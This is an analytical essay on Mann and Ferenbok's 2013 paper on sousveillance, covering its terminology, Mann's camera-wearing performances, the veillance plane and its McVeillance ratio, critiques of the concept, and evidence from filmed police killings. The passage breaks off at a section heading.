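# Mann and Ferenbok's 2013 paper on sousveillance and power

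## What is the paper, and what idea did it start from?

*New Media and the power politics of sousveillance in a surveillance-dominated world* is an article by Steve Mann and Joseph Ferenbok about who gets to watch whom and what changes once ordinary people carry cameras. It appeared in 2013 in the peer-reviewed journal *Surveillance & Society*, volume 11, issue 1/2, pages 18 to 34. Mann and Ferenbok use "surveillance" to mean watching from above, by an authority or an organisation, and "sousveillance" to mean watching from below, by people with no authority over those they watch, as when a bystander films an arrest on a phone.

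Mann and Ferenbok (2013) want a vocabulary for watching from above and from below, which they can apply to the old question of who watches the watchers. They also claim that phones, tablets and wearable computers had by then become so common and well connected that watching from below was reaching a critical mass as a tool of political action. They argue that a society with only surveillance is inherently open to corruption, which sousveillance can challenge and balance. How strongly they mean this is a little unclear even in the abstract, where they write in one sentence that the spread of devices "may" make sousveillance a potentially effective force and in the next that sousveillance "can now" do the balancing.

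Mann is an engineer at the University of Toronto and a performance artist. He has worn computers with cameras, of his own design, since the late 1970s, and VICE's *Panopticon In Reverse* describes a career of staged encounters with shop clerks and other low-level staff. Ferenbok approached the subject from the perspective of the people being filmed. As an assistant professor at the same university's Faculty of Information, he led a project that used street interviews and workshops to find out what Canadians knew about video surveillance and their rights over the information it collects. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *What Do Canadians Know About Their Video/Visual Privacy?* (2013) summarises the project.

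### The words

"Surveillance" is French, from *sur* (above) and *veiller* (to watch). Mann replaced *sur* with *sous* (below) to make "sousveillance". English already has "oversight" for surveillance, and Mann's online note *McVeillance* (2012) gives "undersight" as the literal translation of "sousveillance". "Veillance", without a prefix, is the neutral word for watching in any direction. Mann points out that a person can favour both surveillance and sousveillance, and so simply favour more watching, which is why sousveillance in this sense is not the same as opposing surveillance.

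Mann had already given fuller definitions in 2004. *Sousveillance* describes surveillance as recording by a higher entity that is neither a peer of the people recorded nor a party to what they are doing. Sousveillance can reverse either condition. Hierarchical sousveillance reverses the rank, as when citizens photograph police, shoppers photograph shopkeepers, or passengers photograph cab drivers. Mann adds that these roles often switch, since a cab driver may be a passenger in another cab the next day. In personal sousveillance, people record their own lives from eye level, as participants, and need not have a quarrel with anyone.

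Defining sousveillance by rank can easily give a different result from defining it by participation. A police officer who wears a camera during an arrest takes part in the event and also has power over the person being filmed. The blog post *In a Veillance Society, can we resist dataveillance of our selves?* (2014) describes surveillance as watching by those with power *or* by non-participants, and sousveillance as watching by those without power *or* by participants, so the officer's camera would count as both. Thomsen (2019), in *The concepts of surveillance and sousveillance*, complains that nobody had rigorously defined either term, and that sousveillance is especially hard to delimit. The loose definitions cause little trouble in the central cases, such as a bystander filming the police.

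### The panopticon, and a way to answer it

The paper's starting idea goes back to the panopticon, a building design that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed for prisons, schools, hospitals and workplaces. An observer can look at any inmate at any moment, and the inmates cannot tell when they are being watched, so they have to behave as though they always are. This depends on the observer being able to see the inmates without being seen. In *Discipline and Punish*, Michel Foucault used the design as a model of how modern power works. People who know that they are permanently visible will discipline themselves, and the authority hardly needs to use force.

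Ten years earlier, in the same journal, Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) argued in *Sousveillance* that shops and public places had become a new kind of panopticon. A customer under a dark plastic ceiling dome does not know whether there is a camera inside or who might be watching. One response is to regulate when cameras run and who may see the footage. Mann and colleagues distrusted regulation, calling it "as much pacifier as solution", because outside agents would still hold and exchange the information. They preferred to give the same tools to the people being watched, and called the result an "inverse panopticon". They saw this as a form of reflectionism, Mann's earlier term for using an organisation's own technology as a mirror to confront it with its behaviour.

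Mann and his colleagues' best-known example was George Holliday, a Los Angeles resident who happened to videotape police officers beating Rodney King. The uproar led to the officers' trial. The group wanted to see what happened when people made such recordings on purpose.

### What the wearers did in 2001

They reported five performances in the main shopping district of a large English-Canadian city. Mann invented the equipment, designed the performances and carried them out with his students. The method came from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied unspoken rules by breaking them and watching how people reacted.

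In the first street performance, the wearer walked through evening crowds with a projector and a backpack battery, showing live video of passers-by on the pavement with a web address. People saw the ".com" and asked what was for sale, and they rarely minded appearing in what looked like an advertisement. The second street performance hid the camera, and most passers-by were captivated and tried to find it. People began to object when the wearers took the same equipment into shopping malls, and Mann and colleagues report more objections in more heavily surveilled spaces.

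The third performance made the recording impossible to miss. The wearer had an ordinary consumer camera on their head that flashed and clicked loudly every 19 seconds. Shop staff and guards often objected, but any sign that the wearer was not responsible calmed them down. Some wearers said that the device ran by itself, or that it was screwed to their head. Others said that a contract obliged them to take pictures, or spoke loudly into a headset to a remote "boss" about the complaints. Mann and colleagues arranged these excuses on a scale from "will not" through "may not" to "cannot". Refusing to stop escalated the situation, being under contract left it neutral, and being unable to stop was usually acceptable. Mann and colleagues compared this with Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which people did as an authority told them.

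Before the fourth performance, the wearers went into shops with hidden cameras and asked what the ceiling domes were. Staff in one place said they were temperature sensors, and a record shop owner said they were light fixtures. For the performance itself, the wearers returned and played the recordings to the staff on flat screens. In the fifth, they wore dark domes themselves, with a glossy corporate brochure that presented the gear as fashion. People entered one establishment one after another in larger and larger domes until somebody complained. A wearer could arrange not to know whether the dome held a camera, and could truthfully tell a guard so, which gave the staff a little of the uncertainty that Bentham's inmates lived with.

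Mann and colleagues concluded that ordinary people often accept being recorded by other ordinary people, but that staff whose job includes surveillance generally do not accept being recorded. They called recording between ordinary people "coveillance", meaning watching from the side. They had also expected surveillers to mind the challenge to their authority more than the pictures. The third performance fits that expectation well, since surveillers tolerated the same camera and flash once the wearer seemed to be obeying somebody.

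The performances are suggestive evidence and not much more. A breaching exercise can show that an unwritten rule exists, and these did, because staff enforced a ban on photography although Mann and colleagues had never seen a sign forbidding it in a large store. But they give no count of encounters or refusals, even where they write that a "majority" of surveillance personnel did not object. The person who invented the idea also performed it. There was no comparison with, say, a tourist holding a normal camera, so it is hard to tell whether people were reacting to being recorded or to a stranger with a flashing headset. The strongest objections came in casinos, jewellers and department stores with many cameras, but this may be because such places have a lot to lose and guards whose job is to be suspicious. Mann and colleagues conclude that staff accepted sousveillance only in the fourth performance,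 although in their account of the third, most staff dropped their objections once the wearer disclaimed control. They themselves suggested that Canadians might be unusually deferential, and that it would be interesting to repeat the exercise elsewhere.

I would not read much about power into it if not for a detail that conflicts with the paper's hopeful tone.

The people facing the wearers' cameras were clerks and guards. Clerks referred the wearers to managers, and some managers pretended to be clerks. Managers said that head office had ordered the surveillance cameras, and head offices said that insurers required them. The wearers never reached anyone who would admit to having decided on the surveillance. Mann and colleagues also wrote of a larger worry that if everybody records everything, the result may serve the existing power structure, because people will have accepted total monitoring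 and helped to supply it.

### The Paris McDonald's

Organisations had objected to Mann's wearable devices long before he staged situations to provoke such objections. In his 2004 account of three decades with the devices, he wrote that hostility from individuals had largely disappeared by the 1990s, while hostility from organisations grew and was worst in the places with the most surveillance. He wrote that guards at the Art Gallery of Ontario pushed him out of the building, and that the chief curator later gave possible copyright infringement as the reason.

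Mann became widely known after an incident on 1 July 2012 at a McDonald's on the Champs-Élysées. He gave his version by email to Laptop Mag's *Cyborg Steve Mann Details Alleged McDonald's Assault*. He said he was in the queue with his wife and two children when an employee told him that the restaurant did not allow cameras. He was wearing his EyeTap, a computerised eyeglass that he says does not come off without tools. He showed a doctor's note, and the staff let him order. After the family sat down, a second employee tried to pull the device off his head. Mann showed the note again, to three employees. One crumpled it, another tore up his other papers, and the man who had grabbed the glasses pushed him out onto the street. Mann said the EyeTap normally keeps images only for a moment, but the damage stopped it from erasing them, so he still had pictures.

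McDonald's denied the assault. In a statement printed in Laptop Mag's *McDonald's Denies Employees Assaulted Human Cyborg Steve Mann*, the company said it had interviewed several staff members individually, and that all described a polite exchange with no physical altercation and no damage to Mann's belongings. A representative confirmed that staff had asked Mann to leave because of his photographic gear. Mann then released an image that appears to show an employee reaching for his glasses. Scientific American's *Professor Offers Proof that McDonald's Tried to Take His Google-Style Glasses* found the claim of politeness odd, because another picture seems to show an employee tearing up the letter, but added that without video nobody could know everything that happened.

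The two sides disagree about the violence but agree that a restaurant sent a customer away because of a camera, which matters most for the theory. Broersma reports in *McDonald's Denies Paris Staff Assaulted Canadian Cyborg* that individual restaurants could set their own policy on photography. That October Mann coined "McVeillance" for the combination of surveillance cameras with a ban on other people's cameras, and the 2013 paper uses the word.

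### What was new in 2013

The wearers in 2001 needed a backpack battery, a projector and an inventor's help. By the time Mann and Ferenbok wrote, a phone could record an encounter and send it to an audience within minutes, and their claim about political force depends on that difference. They also generalized from a particular kind of confrontation to a scheme in which veillance is the broad term and surveillance and sousveillance are its two main forms. They place combinations of the two on a diagram called the veillance plane.

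Mann and Ferenbok probably worked out their argument before June 2013, when the first reports from Edward Snowden's leaked documents, on mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, came out. Their abstract mentions neither Snowden nor the agency, and the paper was published only about two months later, which is very little time for peer review and production. Forno (2013), in *New double issue of Surveillance & Society*, announced the issue containing the paper to a mailing list on 7 August, and CommerceLab's *Keeping score* also gives August for another article in it. The issue's editors, Ball and Wood (2013), did have time to discuss the agency in their introduction, *Political Economies of Surveillance*. Mann and Ferenbok had cameras in mind, and a bystander can't film the secret collection of phone and internet data that Snowden exposed.

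## How does it map surveillance against sousveillance?

Mann and Ferenbok's veillance plane is a diagram with surveillance on one axis and sousveillance on the other. The position of a shop, a street or a whole society on it depends on how much of each it contains. Mann had drawn a version the year before, in his note on McVeillance, because he found the usual picture too simple. He wrote that many conferences and courses treat surveillance as a single line from privacy, where there is little of it, to security, where there is a lot. An argument about cameras is then about how much surveillance to allow.

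Mann's counterexample is somebody who photographs a police officer in a public place. This is legal, he writes, but the officer might smash the camera. The photograph is hard to place on the line because it doesn't add surveillance, since the photographer has no authority over the officer, and doesn't reduce it either. Two restaurants with eight ceiling cameras each would also be at the same point on the line, even if one lets customers take pictures and the other throws them out, as the Paris McDonald's did with Mann.

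Mann put sousveillance on a second axis, at right angles to surveillance. He calls the two "orthogonal", meaning that either can, in principle, rise or fall while the other stays the same. A restaurant can add ceiling cameras without changing its rule on phones, and its customers can all buy phones while the number of ceiling cameras stays the same. In practice the two probably affect each other, because whoever owns the building can both install cameras and ban other people's. The diagram still works, because it only requires that the two amounts can be measured separately.

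Mann defines veillance, the neutral term, as the vector sum of surveillance and sousveillance. A restaurant with eight ceiling cameras and two customers' cameras sits at the point (8, 2). He also suggests that veillance might be "simply the total number of cameras", which here is ten. But the arrow from the centre of the diagram to (8, 2) has a length of √(8² + 2²), or about 8.2. The difference has no political significance, but it is an early sign that the diagram and the arithmetic don't quite match.

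### The regions

Each axis has zero at its centre, with more watching in one direction and opposition to watching in the other. The two axes create four main directions and four diagonals, like the points of a compass. In *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)*, Mann (2016) interprets the compass as a chart of what a society permits and prohibits, and names a type of society for each diagonal. Most of the examples below come from the media scholar Vian Bakir, who worked with the 2013 version of the plane first in the blog post *In a Veillance Society, can we resist dataveillance of our selves?* and then at greater length in *Veillant Panoptic Assemblage* (Bakir, 2015).

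| Region | Surveillance | Sousveillance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equiveillance | For | For | A street camera and a bystander both record an arrest |
| McVeillance | For | Against | Platforms at central London train stations |
| Univeillance | Against | For | End-to-end encrypted messages |
| Counterveillance | Against | Against | Living entirely off the network |

Counterveillance is the easiest of these to define and perhaps the hardest to practise. Bakir's extreme case is Osama bin Laden in hiding, cut off from all networked communication. The blog post gives a milder example, a clutch bag by the artist Adam Harvey that repels flash photography. The bag does not fit the region very well, because it blocks other people's hand-held cameras but not ceiling cameras, which normally have no flash.

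Univeillance has had more than one meaning. In 2012 Mann called that corner "Anti-McVeillance" and gave the example of a person who wears a camera into a McDonald's while vandalising the restaurant's own cameras, though he added that he was not so violent himself. Bakir's blog post explains univeillance as one-party consent, where one person records another who does not know or has not agreed. The 2015 article takes the term from a separate 2013 essay by Mann and explains it as blocking surveillance while leaving sousveillance possible. Encryption is an example because it keeps the authorities out of a conversation but still lets people talk and record.

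Secretly filming a friend and encrypting a message look different, but the law on recorded conversations probably links them. Under a one-party consent rule, a participant may record a conversation, but an outsider may not listen in without a participant's consent. If sousveillance means recording by a participant, the rule allows sousveillance and restrains surveillance, as the 2015 definition requires. If sousveillance means watching by the less powerful, the rule no longer links the two explanations, since it also lets a manager secretly record a meeting with a junior employee.

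Equiveillance, the region that Mann and Ferenbok want a society to reach, is hard to place on the diagram. If it means equal amounts of both kinds of watching, then every point on one diagonal qualifies, from an empty field with no cameras to the maximum of both, which the blog post calls "total veillance". In a passage from the 2013 paper that Bakir quotes, Mann and Ferenbok call for "extensive" means of watching, which rules out the empty field. They also require that "the power requirements to enact change from below are marginal", and neither axis shows this second condition. Two towns could have the same number of cameras, divided the same way between police and residents, but residents might get a brutal officer dismissed in one town and be ignored in the other.

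### Eight cameras against two

Mann followed his first definition of McVeillance, as a practice, with a second one. He introduced it with "more precisely", and it is a number, the ratio of surveillance to sousveillance. The abstract of *New Media and the power politics of sousveillance in a surveillance-dominated world* keeps the ratio. With *S* for surveillance and *s* for sousveillance, Mann's example is a restaurant that has eight surveillance cameras and two customers with cameras:

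M = S / s = 8 / 2 = 4

Mann thought that this made McVeillance an objective measure, whatever good or bad purposes the cameras might serve. But if forty customers bring phones into the restaurant and it forbids them all to take pictures, the ratio falls to 8/40, or 0.2. That suggests sousveillance is dominant, even though the restaurant fits the first definition of McVeillance exactly. One could count only the cameras that customers may use, but a complete ban would then make the ratio 8/0, which is undefined. The formula therefore fails in the case that Mann coined the word for. Treating the ratio as infinite doesn't help much, because a corner shop with one camera and an airport with a thousand would then score the same.

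Mann also writes McVeillance as a difference, surveillance minus sousveillance. With ordinary numbers this gives 8 − 2 = 6 and not 4. He says that the axes have to be logarithmic if the two formulas are to agree, and this is correct up to a point. A logarithm in base 2 is the number of times one must double 1 to reach a given figure, so 8 becomes 3 and 2 becomes 1:

log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 3 − 1 = 2 = log₂ 4

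The subtraction gives the logarithm of the ratio, and the ratio itself is still 4. One advantage of this version is that a perfect balance comes out as zero, with surveillance-heavy places above it and sousveillance-heavy places below.

But a logarithmic axis does not fit the compass. Zero on such an axis stands for one camera, and a count of no cameras lies infinitely far away, so the compass loses its centre. It also loses half of each axis. Mann argued that there can be a negative number of cameras: McDonald's destroyed his, so it owes him one, much as a borrower owes money. Negative numbers have no logarithm. (A point below zero on the scale means a fraction of a camera, which is something else.)

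Keeping both the ordinary axes and the ratio is worse. A restaurant with eight cameras that has destroyed one customer's camera scores 8/−1, or −8. If it destroys seven more, it scores 8/−8, or −1, so the figure shrinks towards zero as the damage grows. Someone who has disabled eight surveillance cameras and two hand-held ones scores −8/−2, or 4, the same as Mann's original restaurant, despite being in the opposite corner of the compass. Subtraction avoids these problems, giving 9 and 16 for the two camera-smashing restaurants and −6 for the person who attacks both kinds, but the 2013 abstract uses a ratio.

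The ratio also ignores the total number of cameras. A shopping centre with 800 surveillance cameras and 200 customers' cameras has a McVeillance of 4, just like the restaurant with eight and two. On the plane, the two places are far apart on the same straight line from the centre, and the ratio measures only the slope of that line. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. A value of 4 may be a fair summary of which side has the advantage in both places. But a thousand cameras are much worse than ten for a visitor who doesn't want to be filmed, and 200 customers will probably record a guard's misconduct from some angle, while two might both miss it.

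### What would a balance measure?

Bakir's post appeared on the blog of DATA-PSST, a British series of academic seminars on transparency and surveillance. A commenter on the post *In a Veillance Society, can we resist dataveillance of our selves?*, which draws on talks by Mann and by Ball, asked "how many sousveillant cameras are equal to one surveillant camera?" In Mann's ratio, the answer is one, though there is no obvious reason why it should be.

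The most literal way to improve the count is to weight each camera by what it can see, and Mann later proposed mathematics that might do this. He treats the space around a sensor as if it held a wave, ψ, and integrates ψ multiplied by its complex conjugate over time. The result is meant to indicate how likely the sensor is to recognise somebody at a given spot. It grows as a person approaches the camera, usually falls off towards the edges of the view, and is very low for a distant face that fills less than one pixel. In the restaurant, one could add up these values at each table and replace "eight cameras" with a figure closer to how visible a customer is. This would measure seeing better, but it would still leave out what anybody does with the pictures.

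If the eight ceiling cameras run for twelve hours and the two customers film for five minutes each, the cameras produce 96 hours of video and the customers produce ten minutes. Measuring footage instead of counting cameras therefore raises the ratio from 4 to 576. But if nobody watches the 96 hours and a million people watch one of the customers' clips, a measure of reach would put the customers far ahead. Mann accounts for this in his 2012 note with his own word, "swollag", for how effective sousveillance is once people spread it through social media and it leads to a change in policy, but he never put the quantity into the equation.

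Where a recording belongs may also depend on who holds it. The same comment raises the question of when a selfie sent from a phone to the cloud stops being sousveillance, since Mann's 2005 definition covered storing and transmitting information as well as capturing it. A camera could thus start on one axis and end up contributing to the other. Counting becomes harder still when it includes more than cameras. In an essay published by the IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of technology, Mann and his co-author Mir Adnan Ali reportedly define veillance as watching or recording a person by any means, not only by sight. A phone company's call records would then need a place on the surveillance axis, and it is unclear how many bystanders' phones they should offset.

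The condition about change from below suggests that Mann and Ferenbok cared most about the power to act, which is also the hardest to measure. The restaurant can throw a customer out, a power the customer can't match with any number of cameras. Bakir writes that further research is needed on what would count as an equal balance of power between state and individual. That seems right, and it means that a society can move toward equiveillance but for now has no agreed way to tell when it has got there.

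### Is sousveillance a separate thing at all?

The plane gives surveillance and sousveillance separate axes, but Thomsen argues that they are one kind of watching. Thomsen defines surveillance without reference to rank. A person or organisation carries out surveillance of somebody if it observes them to get information about them, the observation is extensive enough (or is meant to be), and the method is suitable for getting that information. A glance at a stranger's scarf on a train is too brief to count, and a horoscope is not a suitable method. The obvious way to define sousveillance is then to add the condition that the watcher has less power than the watched.

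Thomsen first asks what sort of power this is. It might be money, physical strength, social status, the legal ability to do harm, or knowledge about the other side, and each would give a different concept. There is also the question of how big the gap must be, as hardly any two people are exactly equal. But Thomsen puts most weight on three imaginary cases:

- In *Tinker Tailor*, an isolated Swedish intelligence agent in Cold War Moscow shadows a group of KGB agents.
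- In *Paparazzi*, a poor and friendless immigrant stakes out a Hollywood star's holiday home to sell photographs to the tabloids.
- In *Corp-Sec*, a small farmer puts up cameras against saboteurs from a vast farming company that wants the land.

All three look like ordinary surveillance, and in each the watcher is weaker than the watched under some plausible definition of power. If nothing can be both surveillance and sousveillance, then a weaker watcher is not enough to make watching sousveillance. Thomsen tries other conditions, such as openness, public access to the recordings and moral goodness, and finds counterexamples to each. Public CCTV often operates openly, and motorists who photograph speed cameras so that others can speed elsewhere without being caught are watching from below for no good purpose. Thomsen tentatively concludes that scholars should drop the word "sousveillance"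 and speak of citizens' surveillance of their governments.

Thomsen cites the 2003 paper on the shop performances, not the 2013 one, and leaves out Mann's other test, participation. By this test, the spy and the photographer are both doing surveillance, as intuition says, because the spy has no part in the KGB's business and the photographer has none in the star's holiday. But a bystander who films an arrest, the central example of sousveillance, has no part in the arrest either. If sousveillance requires both low rank and participation, the bystander is excluded, and if either is enough, the spy and the photographer count as well as the bystander.

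Asking who has authority where the cameras are helps classify the farmer's case. The farmer is poorer than the company but makes the rules on the farm, as a shopkeeper does in a shop, so the farmer's cameras are surveillance in Mann's sense as well as Thomsen's. This does not resolve the cases of the spy and the photographer.

The best reply is that surveillance and sousveillance don't exclude each other. *Sousveillance as a Response to Surveillance* reproduces a passage from another of Mann's essays that classes both as "veillance". They are then directions of one activity, and Waites (2015), in *A Veillance Ansatz*, describes sousveillance as watching in the direction from less power to greater. On this view, the Swedish agent is watching upwards, which can also be called spying. Thomsen's broad definition of surveillance comes close to what Mann means by veillance, so much of the disagreement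 is over which word should be the general term. Van der Laarse and Neuman (2021), who distinguish the two terms in their own work on inverse surveillance, concede that "surveillance" could serve as the umbrella term.

I think this reply preserves the plane as a way of picturing who watches whom, but Thomsen's questions about the kind and amount of power remain, and they matter when anyone counts cameras. Suppose a police officer with a body camera walks into Mann's restaurant. Classified by rank, the camera is surveillance, and the McVeillance rises to 9/2, or 4.5. Classified by participation, it is sousveillance, and the figure falls to 8/3, or about 2.7. If the camera counts as both, the figure is 9/3, or 3.

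## Why should watching from below check power, and does it?

Mann and Ferenbok can argue for more sousveillance without an exact way to count cameras. Their case has four steps, though the second comes from Mann's 2012 note on McVeillance:

1. If a society has only surveillance, nobody watches the watchers, who can then abuse their position.
2. Extra oversight, such as a committee that watches the police, doesn't solve this, because somebody then has to watch the committee.
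3. Phones, networks and publishing channels have brought sousveillance to a critical mass.
4. Sousveillance can therefore balance the risk of corruption that comes with surveillance alone.

The first step of the argument is hard to dispute. Those who run the cameras often write the rules on who may see the footage, and they can lose footage that embarrasses them. Mann's example is Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician whom London police shot dead in 2005 after mistaking him for someone else. Mann writes that the police seized the hard drives of four surveillance systems in the area and later reported that all were blank, but that people nearby had captured the incident on camera phones. He cites only a Wikipedia article for this. Prosecutors never charged an officer over the death, so the case is better evidence for his distrust of official footage than for his hope that phone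 footage will check power.

### The ladder

Mann argues for the second step by picturing society as a ladder. He starts with a town that puts cameras only on its east side. Some criminals move west, and some crimes stop in the east while new ones begin in the west, where the opportunities are better. If the town then puts cameras in the west as well, no street is left unwatched. Mann suggests that crime may then move upward, from people on the street to the police officers, shopkeepers and cab drivers who watch them.

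Mann proposes a market mechanism. Cameras help the police to catch thieves, so fewer stolen goods come up for sale. Buyers still want them, so prices rise, and theft may become profitable for people who already hold better positions. He doesn't mean that pickpockets become senior police officers. Mann compares easy thefts to low-hanging fruit. Once it has gone, the fruit higher up is worth more, and people already on the ladder have the shortest climb to reach it.

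Surveillance cameras can also be used to commit crimes. Mann cites a newspaper report about a security guard in Edinburgh who used CCTV to follow a cleaner around a visitor attraction, made lewd comments to her by radio and eventually assaulted her. She said footage had gone missing that could have proved the assault.

Mann thinks the oversight meant to deal with people like the guard may only push corruption further up. In his example, watching police officers moves it to the chief of police, and a congressional investigation of the chief moves it to the president. He compares surveillance to locking the basement doors of a building and leaving the upper ones open. He concedes that "surveillance causes corruption" would be an oversimplification, and he leaves measuring the effect to future research. He has some documented instances but no estimate of how common they are.

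The market explanation is the weakest part of this argument. A higher price for stolen phones gives an officer no new reason to take bribes, because bribes don't replace the phones and wallets that pickpockets no longer steal. The Edinburgh guard wasn't responding to prices either. The argument still supports the smaller claim that cameras aimed at less powerful people leave more powerful people free to misbehave, since that doesn't require any crime to move.

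Even if crime did move up to more powerful people, bystanders would have trouble filming it. They can film a police officer in the street, and Mann's own examples of people to film (police, shopkeepers, reckless cab drivers) are all just one level above them. But a minister who takes a bribe probably does so in a private office. Sousveillance by passers-by therefore works worst at the level where Mann expects the most serious corruption. His reasoning about the east side of town also applies to phones. If cameras displace crime, bystanders' cameras may displace police violence into cells and vehicles, where there are no bystanders.

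In the abstract of the 2013 paper, Mann and Ferenbok give only the conclusion of this argument, that the possibility of corruption is inherent in a society with oversight and no "undersight". They answer the second step on page 30, in a passage Bakir quotes, where they write that in a balanced system people below would probably see and evaluate "even the powers of oversight". The chain of watchers then no longer needs a top, because it loops back to the public.

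### Critical mass

The third step is about numbers. Mann and Ferenbok attribute the critical mass to a convergence of transmission, mobility and channels through which people distribute recordings and respond to them. Their abstract doesn't say how many cameras are enough, but a simple calculation shows why a threshold is plausible. Suppose that ten people see an arrest and each has a 5 per cent chance of recording it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is

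1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

If phones raise each person's chance to 50 per cent, the result is

1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.999

An officer in front of the second crowd has to assume that a recording exists, much as Bentham's prisoners had to assume that a guard was looking. This doesn't constrain an officer who makes an arrest without witnesses.

A companion paper by Mir Adnan Ali and Mann makes an economic case for sousveillance, and the philosopher John Danaher questioned a related assumption in it. Ali and Mann argued that recording makes deals safer because each side can prove what the other promised. Some people will refuse to deal with anyone who records them, but Ali and Mann expected such refusals to be rare once people were used to being recorded. In the first of two essays for the IEET, Danaher replied that people will get used to sousveillance only if it spreads. Ali and Mann expected it to spread because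 of its economic benefits, which they had set out to prove. Surveillance avoids this circularity because an authority can impose it without anyone's consent.

Danaher called this a technical objection, and conceded that unequal bargaining power might still lead to some adoption of the technology. The objection has little force against the 2013 paper, because Mann and Ferenbok could point to cameras people already carried in phones they had bought mainly for other reasons.

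Danaher's second IEET essay raises the harder problem that people's own cameras may end up serving surveillance. If careful drivers can get cheaper insurance by recording themselves, an insurer may start to demand recordings from everybody. Danaher also doubts that full records would help citizens much against a bureaucracy, because officials can fall back on complicated rules, vague wording and their own discretion. Records might likewise be of little help against a police officer whose defence depends on whether the force was "reasonable".

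### The power to change something

According to Bakir's paraphrase of page 26, Mann and Ferenbok think surveillance and sousveillance may balance if sousveillance becomes ubiquitous and people combine it with political action for change from below, so they don't claim that cameras are enough. On page 30, they describe a system in which ordinary people need very little power to bring about that kind of change. Such a system "would likely protect whistle-blowers, encourage public fora and debate", and adopt participatory projects and innovations to the system.

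It is unclear whether these four things produce the balance or result from it. "Would likely" suggests that they are results. If so, the passage describes a good society but doesn't explain how a bad one could become like it. Bakir treats them as ways to encourage the balance, and uses them to assess what happened after Snowden's leaks. This reading is more useful because it gives people ways to act besides carrying a camera. It also partly repairs the ladder argument, since a whistle-blower can report what happens in the minister's office.

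### King, Garner and Floyd

The tape of Rodney King's beating is good evidence that a recording can succeed where a complaint fails. Brucato (2015), in *The New Transparency*, quotes the Christopher Commission, the independent inquiry into the Los Angeles police after the beating. The commission wrote that it owed its existence to George Holliday's tape. King's brother had tried to file a complaint without success, and the officers' report was false. After reviewing how the department had handled 700 other complaints, the commission thought the department might have ruled this one "not sustained" without the tape, because it typically didn't count people like King's passengers as independent witnesses. But the jury in the officers' first trial convicted none of them. A federal jury convicted two in 1993.

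In July 2014 a bystander filmed a New York police officer, Daniel Pantaleo, choking Eric Garner on Staten Island. Garner died. A grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial, indicted nobody. The police department fired Pantaleo in 2019.

In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer, Derek Chauvin, knelt on George Floyd's neck for about nine minutes. The department's first statement said Floyd died after a "medical incident". Darnella Frazier, who was 17, had filmed what happened, and the video she posted online discredited the department's account. In April 2021 a jury convicted Chauvin of murder, after the city's police chief testified against him.

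Both videos show an unarmed man telling officers that he can't breathe, so the footage alone probably doesn't explain why one officer went to prison and the other never faced a criminal trial. Garner's case ended in secret grand jury proceedings. In Floyd's case, people protested across the country, and the state's attorney general took over the prosecution. This difference fits Mann and Ferenbok's condition about change from below. But these are only two cases, and they differ in other ways, including how long the officer continued to use force after the man stopped resisting.

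### Minneapolis in 2026

Minneapolis became a test again in January 2026, when an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent fired through the closed door of a house during a federal immigration operation and wounded a young Venezuelan man. According to MPR News' *ICE agent indictment includes new details of shooting that wounded Venezuelan man* (2026), video contradicts an agent's claim that men had assaulted him with a broom and a shovel. In September federal prosecutors charged ICE agent Christian Castro with lying about the shooting. Lucas and Bustillo (2026), in *ICE officer faces federal charges for lying over shooting of Venezuelan immigrant*, called this a rare attempt by the Justice Department to hold immigration officers accountable. Castro has pleaded not guilty (Johnson, 2026, *ICE agent pleads not guilty to federal charges in Minneapolis shooting*).

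The case shows that video can undermine an official's story, but it is not clearly a success for sousveillance. A fixed street camera could have exposed the false claim just as well as a neighbour with a phone, and only the neighbour would be watching from below.

The killing of Alex Pretti in the same city shows that prosecutors and relatives can wait months for other evidence even when a death is on video. Two federal officers shot Pretti on 24 January. In August his father said that "the videos are pretty clear" and that the family wanted accountability (MPR News, *The fatal shooting of Alex Pretti*). Minnesota's prosecutors had obtained key evidence only in July, almost six months after the shooting (Associated Press, *Minnesota prosecutors obtain long withheld evidence in investigation into protest shooting deaths*, 2026). The Justice Department was also investigating, and its staff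 interviewed a witness in September (MPR News, *Federal investigators interview key witness to Alex Pretti shooting, attorneys say*, 2026). On 27 October, Pretti's parents were still calling on federal authorities to share evidence (Keller and Thompson, *Alex Pretti's parents call on feds to share evidence*, 2026).

The family could watch the videos without anyone's permission. For the rest, they depended on the government whose officers had fired the shots.

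### Has filming changed the police?

Brucato thinks the police as an institution have proved resilient to this visibility. Many cop watchers (activists who film the police) expect that the authorities will hold violent officers to account or, if they fail to, that the public will stop seeing the police as legitimate. Brucato finds little sign of either outcome. By 2015, officers' use of force did not appear to be falling, although violent crime was. American police had killed thousands of people in a decade in which prosecutors charged 54 officers over such deaths, and courts had convicted fewer than a third of the officers whose cases had ended.

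Some officers hardly seem to mind being filmed. Brucato describes one in Hurst, Texas, who threatened to kill a restrained 17-year-old in 2012, marched him past the person filming and shouted his own badge number at the camera, unprompted. After the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, over the police killing of Michael Brown, President Obama asked Congress for money to help buy 50,000 body cameras. In Brucato's view, the government responded to the public's demand for accountability by offering more transparency.

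The videos have a selection problem. If an officer puts the baton away because someone is filming, nobody posts the result, so an archive of filmed beatings contains only the cases where filming didn't prevent violence. Such an archive is enough to prove that cameras don't always deter violence, but not to estimate how often they do.

The prosecution figures have a different weakness, because they include killings that nobody filmed and killings that the law allowed. Five years after Brucato, Cacace reported in *Stop Treating The Protests Like Coachella* that 110 officers had been prosecuted since 2005, while there were more than 1,000 killings a year, which is well under one prosecution per hundred deaths. But if the two counts cover the same kind of case, prosecutors charged 54 officers in the first ten years and 56 in roughly the next five, so the annual rate about doubled while phone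 cameras became common. Protests, body cameras and changes in prosecutors' attitudes could all have contributed, and filming may have contributed to the protests. The rise is too small to show that bystanders had restrained the police, but it is slight evidence against the view that nothing had changed.

A better test would compare similar encounters with and without a camera, as researchers have done with police body cameras. David Yokum, Anita Ravishankar and Alexander Coppock randomly assigned body cameras among more than 2,000 officers in Washington, DC, and in 2019 reported no detectable effect on use of force or complaints. This is some evidence against Bentham's idea that people behave better when somebody is watching. It is weaker evidence about filming by bystanders, because a police department controls the footage from its own cameras but not from a stranger's phone. Cacace adds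 that officers can and do switch their body cameras off.

### Power that doesn't come from images

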